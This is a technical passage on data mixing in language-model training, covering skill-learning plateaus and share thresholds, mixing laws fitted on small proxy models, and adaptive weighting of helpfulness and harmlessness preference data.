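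For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that nearly all of the training time comes before any visible improvement. If T(ε) is the time at which the error first falls to ε, then for k ≥ 3

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1−k/2)).

The network's error starts at 50%, and reducing it to 49% takes most of the training time. In a related example, the gradient at the start of training already contains information about which positions matter. Detecting it takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, or 2,500 for n = 50 and k = 3, ignoring constants. A gradient-based mixing method could easily miss a signal this weak in an ordinary batch.

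### Plateaus in learning facts

Factual knowledge is closer to what language models learn from ordinary text. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on biographies of fictional people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They measured the loss only on the attribute values, using sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person.

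The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. A mixing method could easily misclassify the plateau as irreducible loss, because a model can't predict the remaining text without information about individuals.

To find out what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model and trained a second model from scratch with the first one's attention patterns. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens the model uses for each prediction. Except at the very start of training, patterns from later checkpoints helped the second model learn faster. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. The first model had therefore been developing the attention patterns it uses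 to recall facts while its loss stayed flat.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, so it ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. Halving the domain's share of a mixture would halve how often each person appears, so the simplest prediction is that the plateau would last twice as long.

Uneven data shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the person at rank i proportional to 1/iᵃ, where a = 0 means equal frequencies. The plateau was shortest with a between 0.6 and 0.8. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone also increased the final model's knowledge. They suggest that an adaptive scheduler could reduce the variety of the data when performance stops improving, but they did not test one. Such a scheduler would train the model on fewer people, each seen more often, whereas ADO would train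 it on less data from the domain.

### A threshold in the domain's share

The models in that study trained only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of fictional people with web text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They found that giving the biographies a small share of the mix can do more harm than just slowing learning. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and checking whether it produced exactly the right value. Random guessing would be right 0.44% of the time.

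The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. Each accuracy is an average of three runs.

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The change was sharper for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was 0.45% at a share of 30% and about 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues also fixed the share and varied the model size. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size, then quickly rose above 60%. The critical size was larger when the share was smaller.

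Longer training did not make up for a small share. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens with a 20% share of biographies. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. With a 40% share, about 400 exposures per biography had been enough to reach 40% accuracy.

Another comparison kept the number of exposures to each biography constant at about 400. The 70-million-parameter model scored 0.5% when biographies made up 20% of 64 billion training tokens, 39.7% at 40% of 32 billion, and 87.1% at 80% of 16 billion. The last result shows that the model was large enough to store most of the biographies, so the lower scores were due to their smaller share of the training text.

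The training time needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share only when the share was above about 40%. Below that, the time grew much faster as the share shrank. Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the times needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above. At a share of 25%, the actual time was more than 2.9 times what a power law predicted and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted.

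The threshold applies to procedures as well as memorized facts. Gu and colleagues took a mathematical web collection and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. When they mixed this collection with FineWeb-Edu, they found similar jumps as its share or the model size increased. In a typical run at a 40% share, the model saw less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of test problems, so it had learned a procedure. The researchers found the same pattern for picking the largest of 30 numbers.

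Validation loss also changes abruptly at the threshold, so the effect does not come from counting only exact answers as correct. Below the threshold, a loss-driven mixing method therefore gets no signal that the domain contains something learnable, even in a very long run.

How often each fact appears matters more than the domain's share. Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies at 20% but removed some people from the dataset, so the remaining people appeared more often. The table shows the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy over all 1.28 million people.

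| People kept in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Throwing away almost half of the data raised accuracy from chance to about 40%. With real Wikipedia biographies at a 10% share, throwing away half of them quadrupled the number of facts learned.

These thresholds are much higher than the shares of most specialized domains in practice. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. But larger models have lower thresholds. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that appear about one fourteenth as often. Models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families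 showed a similar relation between their size and the popularity of the Wikipedia facts they knew.

Real domains also mix easy and hard material, so a whole domain may improve gradually while each fact or procedure in it has its own threshold. Most of the experiments, apart from the 70-million-parameter runs in the first table, used a single random seed because of their cost.

### Why ignoring a domain can minimize the loss

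Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the items worth most for the space they take. The bag's size represents the model's capacity, the amount of information it can store. An item's value is how much it lowers the average loss over the whole mixture.

The first units of capacity a model uses for web text lower the loss a lot, and later units lower it less. The facts all appear equally often, so each unit used for them lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has learned them all. The model uses its capacity for web text until the next unit would lower the loss more if used for facts. If it runs out of capacity before that point, it learns no facts.

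Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower either the loss on web text by 0.010 or the loss on biographies by 0.030. Multiplying each reduction by that dataset's share gives its effect on the average loss.

| Share of biographies | Unit spent on web text | Unit spent on biographies | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0030 | Web text |
| 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | Web text |
| 25% | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | Equal |
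| 30% | 0.0070 | 0.0090 | Biographies |

The switch comes at 25%, although the biographies themselves are equally easy to learn at every share. In general, let r be the share of the biographies, p the frequency of each fact within them, M the capacity and F(M) the lowest possible loss on web text with that capacity. The model starts to learn facts when

−F′(M) < p · r / (1 − r).

If the loss on web text follows a power law, F(M) = C + A · M^(−α), the threshold share is roughly proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 for FineWeb-Edu, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for model size, fairly close to the 1.15 they measured. In the invented example, doubling the capacity would lower the threshold from 25% to about 12%.

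The argument applies to an ideal learner that has finished training, so it doesn't cover how long a plateau lasts. It does explain why 3,000 exposures were not enough. Even a perfect learner with the same capacity would have used that capacity for web text.

If the goal is the lowest average loss, ignoring a small domain can be the right choice, so a mixing method that cuts the domain's share may be working as its developers intended.

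*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) extends the argument to many domains. It distinguishes a domain's training share from its target weight, which sets how much the domain's loss counts in the final evaluation. If limited capacity is the only constraint, the best training shares equal the target weights. The best mixture would therefore leave a domain with a target weight of 1% and a threshold of 5% unlearned, and cutting its share to zero would not make the evaluation loss any worse. A developer who wants the skill for reasons other than average loss, as with refusal data, has to account for that in the target weights.

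Dai and Zheng add a second effect that favors difficult domains. A model with room for a skill still needs enough examples to learn it well. They represent this with an extra loss of Aᵢ(D·hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) for domain i, where D is the total amount of data, hᵢ is the domain's share, and Aᵢ and aᵢ depend on its difficulty. The extra loss shrinks more slowly in harder domains, so the best mixture gives them more than their target weight, while a method that favors fast learning would give them less. Whether cutting a slow domain's share is correct therefore depends on whether the model lacks the capacity for its skills or has not yet seen enough examples.

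### How an average hides rare skills

Each biography contributes very little to the average loss, and the same is true of rare skills in general. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat a model's knowledge as a large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to k^(−α), with α > 1, and each missing skill costs the same amount c whenever the text calls for it, then the reducible loss after n skills is

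L(n) = c · Σ pₖ over k > n ≈ c · n^(−(α−1)).

The summed loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill all at once. Learning the nth skill removes about (α − 1)/n of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 1.3, the thousandth skill removes 0.03%. If the domain's remaining reducible loss is 0.5, learning that skill lowers the loss by 0.00015, which ordinary variation between batches would hide. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theoretical model's predictions on artificial datasets. They also grouped language models' predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law.

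According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), this model also assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Halving a domain's share would then double the time needed to learn every skill that occurs only there. The assumption is only approximate. The paper notes that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps, and it proposes alternatives.

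Dai and Zheng's version for mixtures assumes that domains share their most common skills but have different rare ones. The value of learning a rare skill is proportional to its domain's share, so cutting the share makes all of the domain's rare skills less valuable. The model first stops learning the ones closest to the limit of its capacity. The following figures use their approximate solution for a small domain whose skill frequencies have α = 1.3, with the rest of the mixture nearly unchanged.

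| Domain's share | Skills the model learns | Domain's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1.00 |
| Half | 59% | 1.17 |
| One tenth | 17% | 1.70 |

Halving the domain's share makes the model lose 41% of the domain's skills but raises its reducible loss by only 17%. The total loss rises by an even smaller percentage because it also includes irreducible loss.

The model fits real domain losses well. Dai and Zheng tested it on 64 language models of 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 Pile domains. Its average error was 2.1%, or 1.5% with the extra term for limited data. The best earlier formula had an error of 2.2% and used far more adjustable parameters. These results support the model's predictions for average losses, but Dai and Zheng did not check which individual skills the language models had learned.

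Raising a small domain's share also has limits, because the model soon sees the same text again. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills. Repetition can bring a skill above its threshold only if the text already contains that skill.

### AI-generated text and longer plateaus

A skill can also become rarer when its domain's share stays the same but AI-generated text replaces some of the human-written text. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures of the two. AI-generated text tends to leave out rare material, partly because language models usually choose likely words and partly because their own training data contained few examples of it.

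Their simplest model is a lookup table that answers correctly on every item it has seen. The frequency of the ith most common item is proportional to i^(−β), and the AI-generated data contains only the k most common items. The error falls at first and then stays flat, because the remaining errors concern rare items that occur only in the real data. It starts falling again after about

kᵝ / π

examples, where π is the proportion of real data. With k = 1,000 and β = 1.5, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 320,000 examples if 10% of the data is real and 1.6 million if 2% is real. The plateau is five times as long because rare items arrive at one fifth of the rate. If there is no real data, the plateau never ends.

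Dohmatob and colleagues found such plateaus in a transformer that learned to calculate greatest common divisors. They also saw a curve of the predicted shape when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text that was 2% original and 98% AI-generated. The formula applies strictly only when each question has one correct answer. In ordinary text, where many continuations are possible, the plateau is less distinct and the learning curve can become S-shaped.

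The real data in this model is like a small domain that is the only source of a skill, and the time spent on the plateau is inversely proportional to its share of the training data. A mixing method that uses only the loss for the whole domain cannot detect that the useful part of it has shrunk.

### The feedback loop

If a method responds to a plateau by cutting the domain's share, and a smaller share lengthens the plateau, the two effects can reinforce each other:

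1. The domain's loss is flat, so the method reduces its share.
2. The model sees less of the domain's text, so the skill takes longer to appear.
3. At the next update the loss is still flat, and the method reduces the share again.

Suppose a skill appears once the model has seen 2 billion tokens from its domain. With a fixed share of 5%, this takes 40 billion tokens of training. Now suppose an adaptive method checks the loss every 10 billion tokens and halves the share whenever the loss is flat. For each 10-billion-token period, the last column shows how much more training the skill would need if the share stopped falling at the start of that period.

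| Period of 10 billion tokens | Share | Domain tokens seen by the end | Training still needed at this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 billion | 40 billion tokens |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.75 billion | 60 billion tokens |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.88 billion | 100 billion tokens |
| 4 | 0.63% | 0.94 billion | 180 billion tokens |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.97 billion | 340 billion tokens |

The model gets closer to the required 2 billion tokens in every period, but the time needed to reach them at the current rate keeps growing. The total never exceeds 1 billion tokens, so the skill never appears, and training never produces evidence that reducing the skill's share was a mistake.

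The loop occurs only if the mixing method's signal falls when the skill's loss plateaus. ADO's signal does. DoReMi's also does if its reference loss is on the same plateau, and Velocitune's does if its target loss is. ODM avoids the loop as long as the loss on the plateau is high.

A weight floor can stop the loop. With a floor of 1%, like ADO's, the skill in the example appears after about 143 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, which is too late for a run of 125 billion tokens but not for one of 200 billion. This calculation assumes that only the total amount of text matters, but the results of Gu and colleagues suggest that a floor below the threshold might not help, however long the run is.

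Transfer from other domains can also end a plateau. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, training first on some people helped the model learn about the others, probably because it uses the same recall mechanism for everyone. A domain may benefit in the same way if other text trains the mechanism that its skill needs. Basic skills that occur in every domain are fairly safe because their total frequency barely changes when one domain loses share, but specialized skills are less protected.

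The loop does little harm if a skill needs few examples. In the invented case, a skill that needs only 0.8 billion tokens appears after 24 billion tokens of training instead of 16 billion. Some procedures need very little data. For example, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy at picking the largest of 30 numbers after fewer than 3,500 different examples, when the modified mathematical collection made up half of the mixture.

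None of these studies observed the whole loop in an adaptive training run. Gu and colleagues showed that a smaller share can delay or prevent learning, but they kept every share fixed during training. Zucchet and colleagues changed their data partway through, but on a preset schedule. The teams that tested ADO used adaptive mixing but did not track a skill on a plateau. The loop is therefore an inference from effects that researchers have measured separately. A direct test would be to mix synthetic biographies with web text, start the biographies' share above the threshold, and compare ADO with a fixed mixture with the same initial shares.

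## Small trial runs and fitted mixing laws

A mixture fixed before training avoids the feedback loop, because no later update can shrink a domain's weight. It can be chosen by training many small models on different mixtures, fitting a function that predicts loss or benchmark score from the domain weights, and solving for the mixture with the best predicted result. This method compares finished models, so a plateau does no harm if the small models get past it. If none of them does, their results contain no sign of the skill, and its domain may get little or no weight in the large model's mixture.

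### From trial runs to a mixture

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. Each model used a different mixture of 17 domains from The Pile, drawn at random around the domains' natural proportions. The team then used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, to predict a model's validation loss on Pile-CC from its mixture. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds of computing. They trained the large model on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

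With that mixture, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks. The score was 46.8% with DoReMi's weights, 45.1% with The Pile's default weights and 45.0% with ODM's. Training on Pile-CC alone matched DoReMi at 46.8%. The search needed about a tenth of DoReMi's compute. The comparison may be unfair to DoReMi and ODM, because Liu and colleagues used the published weights for both methods, rescaled to 17 domains.

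Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, fit a formula instead of decision trees. With M training domains, the validation loss on domain i is

Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ wⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, M.

Here cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ is a positive scale factor. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on domain j affects domain i, and a negative value means training on j lowers the loss on i. The formula came from experiments with GitHub and Pile-CC, in which the logarithm of the reducible loss fell linearly as a domain's weight rose. Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because it would predict an infinite loss at zero weight, whereas real losses stay moderate because of transfer from other domains.

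The formula applies to one model size and one length of training, so they combine it with two scaling laws:

1. Train small models of several sizes on each trial mixture, and extend their loss curves to the planned number of steps.
2. Extend the results to the planned model size.
3. Fit the exponential formula to these predicted losses and find the mixture with the lowest total.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of the resulting mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

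The third method comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which used it to develop its Olmo 3 models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares the design choices behind earlier methods and finds that the number of trial runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains, m. It recommends at least 3(m + 1) runs.

| | RegMix | Data mixing laws | Olmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the small models | 1 million | 70 to 410 million | 30 million |
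| Trial mixtures | 512 for 17 domains | 20 for 7 domains | 75 for 24 domains |
| Fitted function | Decision trees | Exponential formula | Exponential formula for each task |
| Target | Loss on Pile-CC | Validation loss | Bits per byte of correct answers on 52 tasks |

Developers often add or revise domains, and recalculating the full mixture for 64 domains would require 195 new runs each time. Olmix therefore keeps the relative weights of unchanged domains and recalculates the rest. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture after five such updates did 11.6% better on the tasks than one trained on the natural mixture, and the updates took 74% fewer trial runs than full recalculation. However, if the first round mistakenly cuts a domain's weight, later updates keep that weight low relative to the other unchanged domains.

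*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only one 1-million-parameter proxy model for the search and adjusts the mixture as the proxy trains. The search took 1.3 GPU-hours, about 1/550 of the time for RegMix. Each adjustment accounts for only the next training step and favors domains whose gradients align with the validation gradient. FastMix therefore loses the main advantage of comparing finished models, and it is likely to neglect a domain whose gradient is small on a plateau.

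### The ranking assumption

These methods need mixtures to rank in the same order for small and large models, even if the losses differ, so that the best mixture for the small model is also best, or nearly best, for the large one. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues identify the same assumption behind methods that optimize a mixture on one proxy, as DoReMi does.

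Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, make it possible to test the assumption with two formulas. The simpler, additive law predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = E + 1 / (Σ Cᵢ wᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Only the second term contains the mixture. For two mixtures at the same N and D, the last two terms cancel, so a mixture that is better at one scale is better at every scale. In the joint law, A and B can also depend on the mixture, so the best weights can change with model size and training length.

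Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to 160 trial runs on SlimPajama with models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error on C4 was about 0.3% with either law. The additive and joint laws had average errors of 1.2% and 2.5% on GitHub, and 2.1% and 1.6% on ArXiv, respectively. Neither law was clearly better, which suggests that the best mixture changed little over this range, but the tests covered only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion.

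Other tests compare rankings, mostly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. RegMix's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking of 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters. *Olmix* reports a correlation of 0.90 between 30-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, but only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million. The lower figure seems to contradict RegMix, which also used a "1M" model, but Chen and colleagues examined RegMix's public code and found that this model is closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues leave embedding parameters out of their counts, which may explain the difference.

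*Domain2Vec* (2025) found that mixtures of two sources ranked nearly the same at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, though the ranking varied greatly between validation sets. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters, which is only twice the size. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reanalyzed RegMix's runs and found that even a simple formula recovered most of the ranking at 1 billion parameters, but with more uncertainty than at smaller sizes.

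### Where transfer fails

Jiang and colleagues, who developed ADO, were more skeptical. They fitted scaling laws to the smaller models in the Pythia family and used them to predict the losses of the larger ones. Predictions based on only a few small models varied widely, especially for single domains. Adding models made the predictions more accurate.

This does not directly contradict the successful tests. The Pythia test required predicting the loss of a larger model, while a mixing method only needs to rank the mixtures. Shukor and colleagues also had far more runs, and their smallest model was fairly large. Jiang and colleagues accept that transfer may still work, but their result weakens the case for methods that extrapolate each domain's loss from a few small models, particularly for a domain whose loss trend is about to change.

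The training setup can also reverse a ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model and compared the result with the ranking from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. At a common learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. When the small model used a very small learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. This change improves the overall ranking, but it probably also makes a skill that is learned late even less likely to appear in the trial run.

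Small domains are a further difficulty, because a long run repeats them more often than a short one. If a domain has 1 billion tokens and a weight of 5%, a run of 3 billion tokens uses 15% of it, while a run of 100 billion tokens goes through it five times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) measured how far the mixture chosen in small runs was from the best one for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.70–0.85 when the small runs ignored repetition and 0.10–0.15 when they reproduced it.

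Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, used 70-million-parameter models to guide a 12-billion-parameter model, and counted the training tokens needed for every skill in a set to reach a target level. More searching with RegMix found better mixtures for the small model but did not steadily improve the large model's results.

The order of practice transferred better. Choi and colleagues recorded how a small model's mixture shifted toward whichever skill was furthest behind, then replayed that sequence on the large model. All eight large runs reached their targets, using 39% fewer training tokens in total than runs with equal shares of each skill. In a related test on exam subjects, a fixed mixture with the same overall weights gave only about a tenth of the saving. The small models had reached the targets themselves, so these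 experiments do not cover skills that only a large model can learn.

### A fit below the threshold

High rank correlations are weak evidence about any single skill, because they are based on average losses or scores. Two mixtures may be ranked correctly on the average even though only one would teach the large model a rare skill.

In an invented example, small models learn a skill from one domain only when that domain's weight is above 25%, while the large model learns it above 10%. A developer tests small models at weights of 2% to 8%. The table also includes two higher, untested weights.

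| Weight of the domain | Loss in small models | Loss in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 4% | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 6% | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 8% | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 12% (not tested) | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 20% (not tested) | 3.00 | 1.40 |

The curve 3.00 + 0.16 · exp(−34.7w) fits the four tested losses almost perfectly and predicts a loss of 3.00 at every higher weight. If each percentage point given to the domain raises the loss on web text by 0.005, and the developer wants the lowest sum of the two losses, the fitted optimum is about 7%. According to the curve, going from there to 20% would lower the domain's loss by 0.014 and raise the loss on web text by 0.065. A developer relying on the curve would therefore reject the change, even though it would lower the domain's loss by 1.61 in the large model.

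If the small models had shown no improvement, the fitted optimum would be zero. Testing weights of 12% and 20% would not have helped, because both are below the small models' threshold.

The exponential formula is poorly suited to thresholds, where loss stays flat as a domain's weight rises and then drops. When a domain's coefficient is negative, the predicted loss instead falls fastest near zero weight and then flattens out. Decision trees can represent a sudden drop, but only if some trial runs contain it. RegMix's trial mixtures average out to the natural weights, so a domain with a natural weight of 0.4% can be expected to exceed 25% in at most about 8 of 512 runs. Shukor and colleagues, by contrast, kept every trial weight above 10%, so they did not observe what happens to a domain at 1%.

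Model size probably matters more than the choice of formula. Gu and colleagues, who found the thresholds in knowledge acquisition, warn that a small model's results on a small domain may be little or no guide to a larger model's. By their estimate of how the threshold changes with size, a fact must appear about 56 times as often in the training data for a 30-million-parameter model to learn it as for a 1-billion-parameter model. If the larger model can learn from a domain that makes up 1% of its mixture, that domain might have to make up more than half of the small model's mixture.

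Short trial runs add to the problem. Olmix trains its small models on 3 billion tokens and its 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion. If a skill needs 500 million tokens from its domain, a weight of 0.5% is enough in the 100-billion-token run, but the 3-billion-token run needs about 17%. Liu and colleagues found that training their small models beyond about 0.25 billion tokens hardly improved the predicted ranking, and that training more models helped more than training each one longer. Using many very short runs makes sense for the average loss on web text, but such runs are the least likely to get past a plateau.

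Dai and Zheng show why extrapolation can still work for whole domains. They fitted a model only to smaller runs and used it to find effective mixtures for larger ones. The fitted model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law, so the skills that small language models learn can be used to estimate how many others remain. This doesn't work for a narrow domain with one important skill, because there is no such pattern to extrapolate.

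### What Olmix's limits do

Olmix includes a penalty that keeps the mixture near the natural one. Chen and colleagues added it because the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in the large model, owing to errors in the fit and in the transfer between sizes. They minimize the predicted loss plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen weights are from the natural weights n. If no other limit applies, the solution satisfies

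wᵢ ∝ nᵢ · exp(bᵢ/λ),

where bᵢ is the predicted fall in loss per unit of extra weight for domain i. No domain with a positive natural weight can reach zero, so the penalty gives some protection to a skill that the trial runs missed. The protection is weak, however. With the recommended λ of 0.05, a domain whose predicted benefit is 0.1 lower than that of the others ends up with about 14% of its natural weight relative to theirs.

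A second limit caps the number of times training may repeat a domain. With at most four passes, a domain of 10 million tokens can make up at most 0.04% of a 100-billion-token run. The cap prevents wasteful repetition, but it can also keep a small domain below the threshold for learning its skill. In that case, the developer needs more text of the same kind.

### Benchmark scores as targets

Fitting the function to benchmark scores instead of average loss has a clear advantage for rare skills, because a skill that barely changes a domain's loss may raise accuracy on a suitable test from 25% to 80%. The developer can also decide how much the skill should count, regardless of how often it occurs in the training text. Olmix fits a separate function for each of its 52 tasks, which gave better mixtures than fitting one function to the average.

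Fitting a mixing law to test scores loses its advantage when the small models are still guessing. On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A law fitted to such scores will show either no effect of the mixture or one that is due to chance. Larger models can have the same problem. In the RegMix experiments, the 64 models with 1 billion parameters all scored close to chance on LogiQA, between 23.2% and 27.7%.

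Olmix reduces this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte. This measure can improve while accuracy is still at chance, but the improvement may reflect either partial progress or only familiarity with the style of the answers. Below the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, even a continuous measure does not show that a threshold is near.

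### Finding the data before the skill appears

Even a good test of a skill does not show which texts teach it. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixer*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because a developer needs to know which data help a skill to train for it, but this is hard to determine until a model has begun to show the skill. Training on every possible selection of data would answer the question, but it would require an infeasible amount of compute.

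Their solution uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They train a small model. For each of eight benchmarks, they find the checkpoint that does best and estimate how much each training example would help that checkpoint with the task. They use the estimates to regroup the text and set each group's weight. This improved performance by up to 1.93%.

The circularity returns if the small model never learns the skill, because there is then no good checkpoint to choose. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the best checkpoint came 5% of the way through training for a 75-million-parameter model and 85% of the way through for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model may have learned the task quickly and then become worse at it, or its score may have peaked early by chance.

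AutoMixer gives later checkpoints more influence on the assumption that their tasks take longer to learn, which should help slowly learned skills. But this rule can make a skill that is too hard for the small model look like one that needs little attention. For example, the 75-million-parameter model's BoolQ checkpoint would have a twentieth of the influence of its checkpoint for HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which the model peaked at the end of training.

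### Trial runs on the model itself

Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, remove the difference in size by running the trials on the model they are training. Their method, OP-MIX, uses low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behavior while its original parameters stay fixed. In pretraining it works as follows:

1. Train the model on the natural mixture for the first 20% of the token budget.
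2. Starting from this model, train one adapter on each domain.
3. Average the adapters in many different proportions, and measure the loss of each combination. Each one stands in for a model trained on the corresponding mixture.
4. Fit the exponential formula to the results, choose the best mixture with a penalty like Olmix's, and continue training the full model on it.

With five domains and models of 150 to 530 million parameters, OP-MIX improved average perplexity by 6.3% over the natural mixture. It also beat Olmix by 5–6% at every model size. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the trials' starting point, since a separate small model may learn differently from the large one.

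This solves only part of the problem for late skills. The trial model is no longer too small to learn a skill that needs a large model, but the trials are still short and take place early in training. In the example of three loss curves, a run of 80,000 steps would reach the 20% mark at step 16,000, while the skill in domain C appears around step 60,000. Up to step 16,000, C has had the same losses as the noisy domain B, and a short adapter run would probably not distinguish them. The mixture chosen at that point would then be used for the remaining 80% of training.

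Repeating the trials later would help if the skill had begun to emerge by then. OP-MIX takes little enough compute to repeat, and Hu and colleagues do so whenever new data arrive in later stages of training. The first mixture still matters because it determines how much of domain C the model sees before the second trial.

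## Adaptive mixing of helpfulness and harmlessness data

The methods described so far mostly choose text for pretraining. Developers usually teach a model to be helpful and harmless later, with much smaller datasets, and they must also decide how much of each dataset to use. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) adapts excess loss to this stage. It trains a specialist model on each dataset and gives the most weight to the dataset where the final model is furthest behind its specialist. This should protect a slowly learned skill better than DoReMi does, as long as the specialist has learned it.

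### Preference training with DPO

Preference data consists of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better. In harmlessness data, the better response might be a refusal and the worse one a harmful answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the better response more strongly than it did at the start. The loss on one example is

−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

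where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ the worse one, p the current model's probability for a response, p₀ the starting model's probability, and β a positive constant. This is the standard form, as in *D2PO* (2026). The AutoMixAlign paper omits the logarithms inside the bracket, probably by mistake.

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every example. DPO losses on different datasets therefore start at the same level, unlike pretraining losses. If the model starts on a plateau, its loss stays near 0.69.

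Papers on DPO call the starting model the "reference model". DoReMi's reference model has a different role, closer to that of AutoMixAlign's specialists.

### How AutoMixAlign works

1. Train one specialist per dataset with DPO, always from the same starting model.
2. Calculate each specialist's loss on every example in its own dataset and store the results.
3. Train the generalist, which is the final model, on all the datasets. On each example, subtract the specialist's stored loss from the generalist's loss and replace negative results with zero. The average over a dataset is its excess loss, Eᵢ.
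4. After each batch, raise the weights of the datasets with the largest excess losses.

The aim is to minimize the largest Eᵢ. Clipping each example separately prevents good results on some examples from offsetting bad results on others, much as DoReMi's clipping does for tokens.

The specialists are as large as the generalist, which avoids the risk that a small proxy model can't learn a skill. The weights also change while the final model trains, whereas DoReMi fixes them beforehand. The procedure takes about as many training steps as two ordinary DPO runs, however many datasets there are.

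The generalist also trains on the clipped excess loss itself, so an example has no further effect on training once the generalist matches the specialist on it. DoReMi uses excess loss only to set the weights and trains its final model on the ordinary loss.

### Reweighting and resampling

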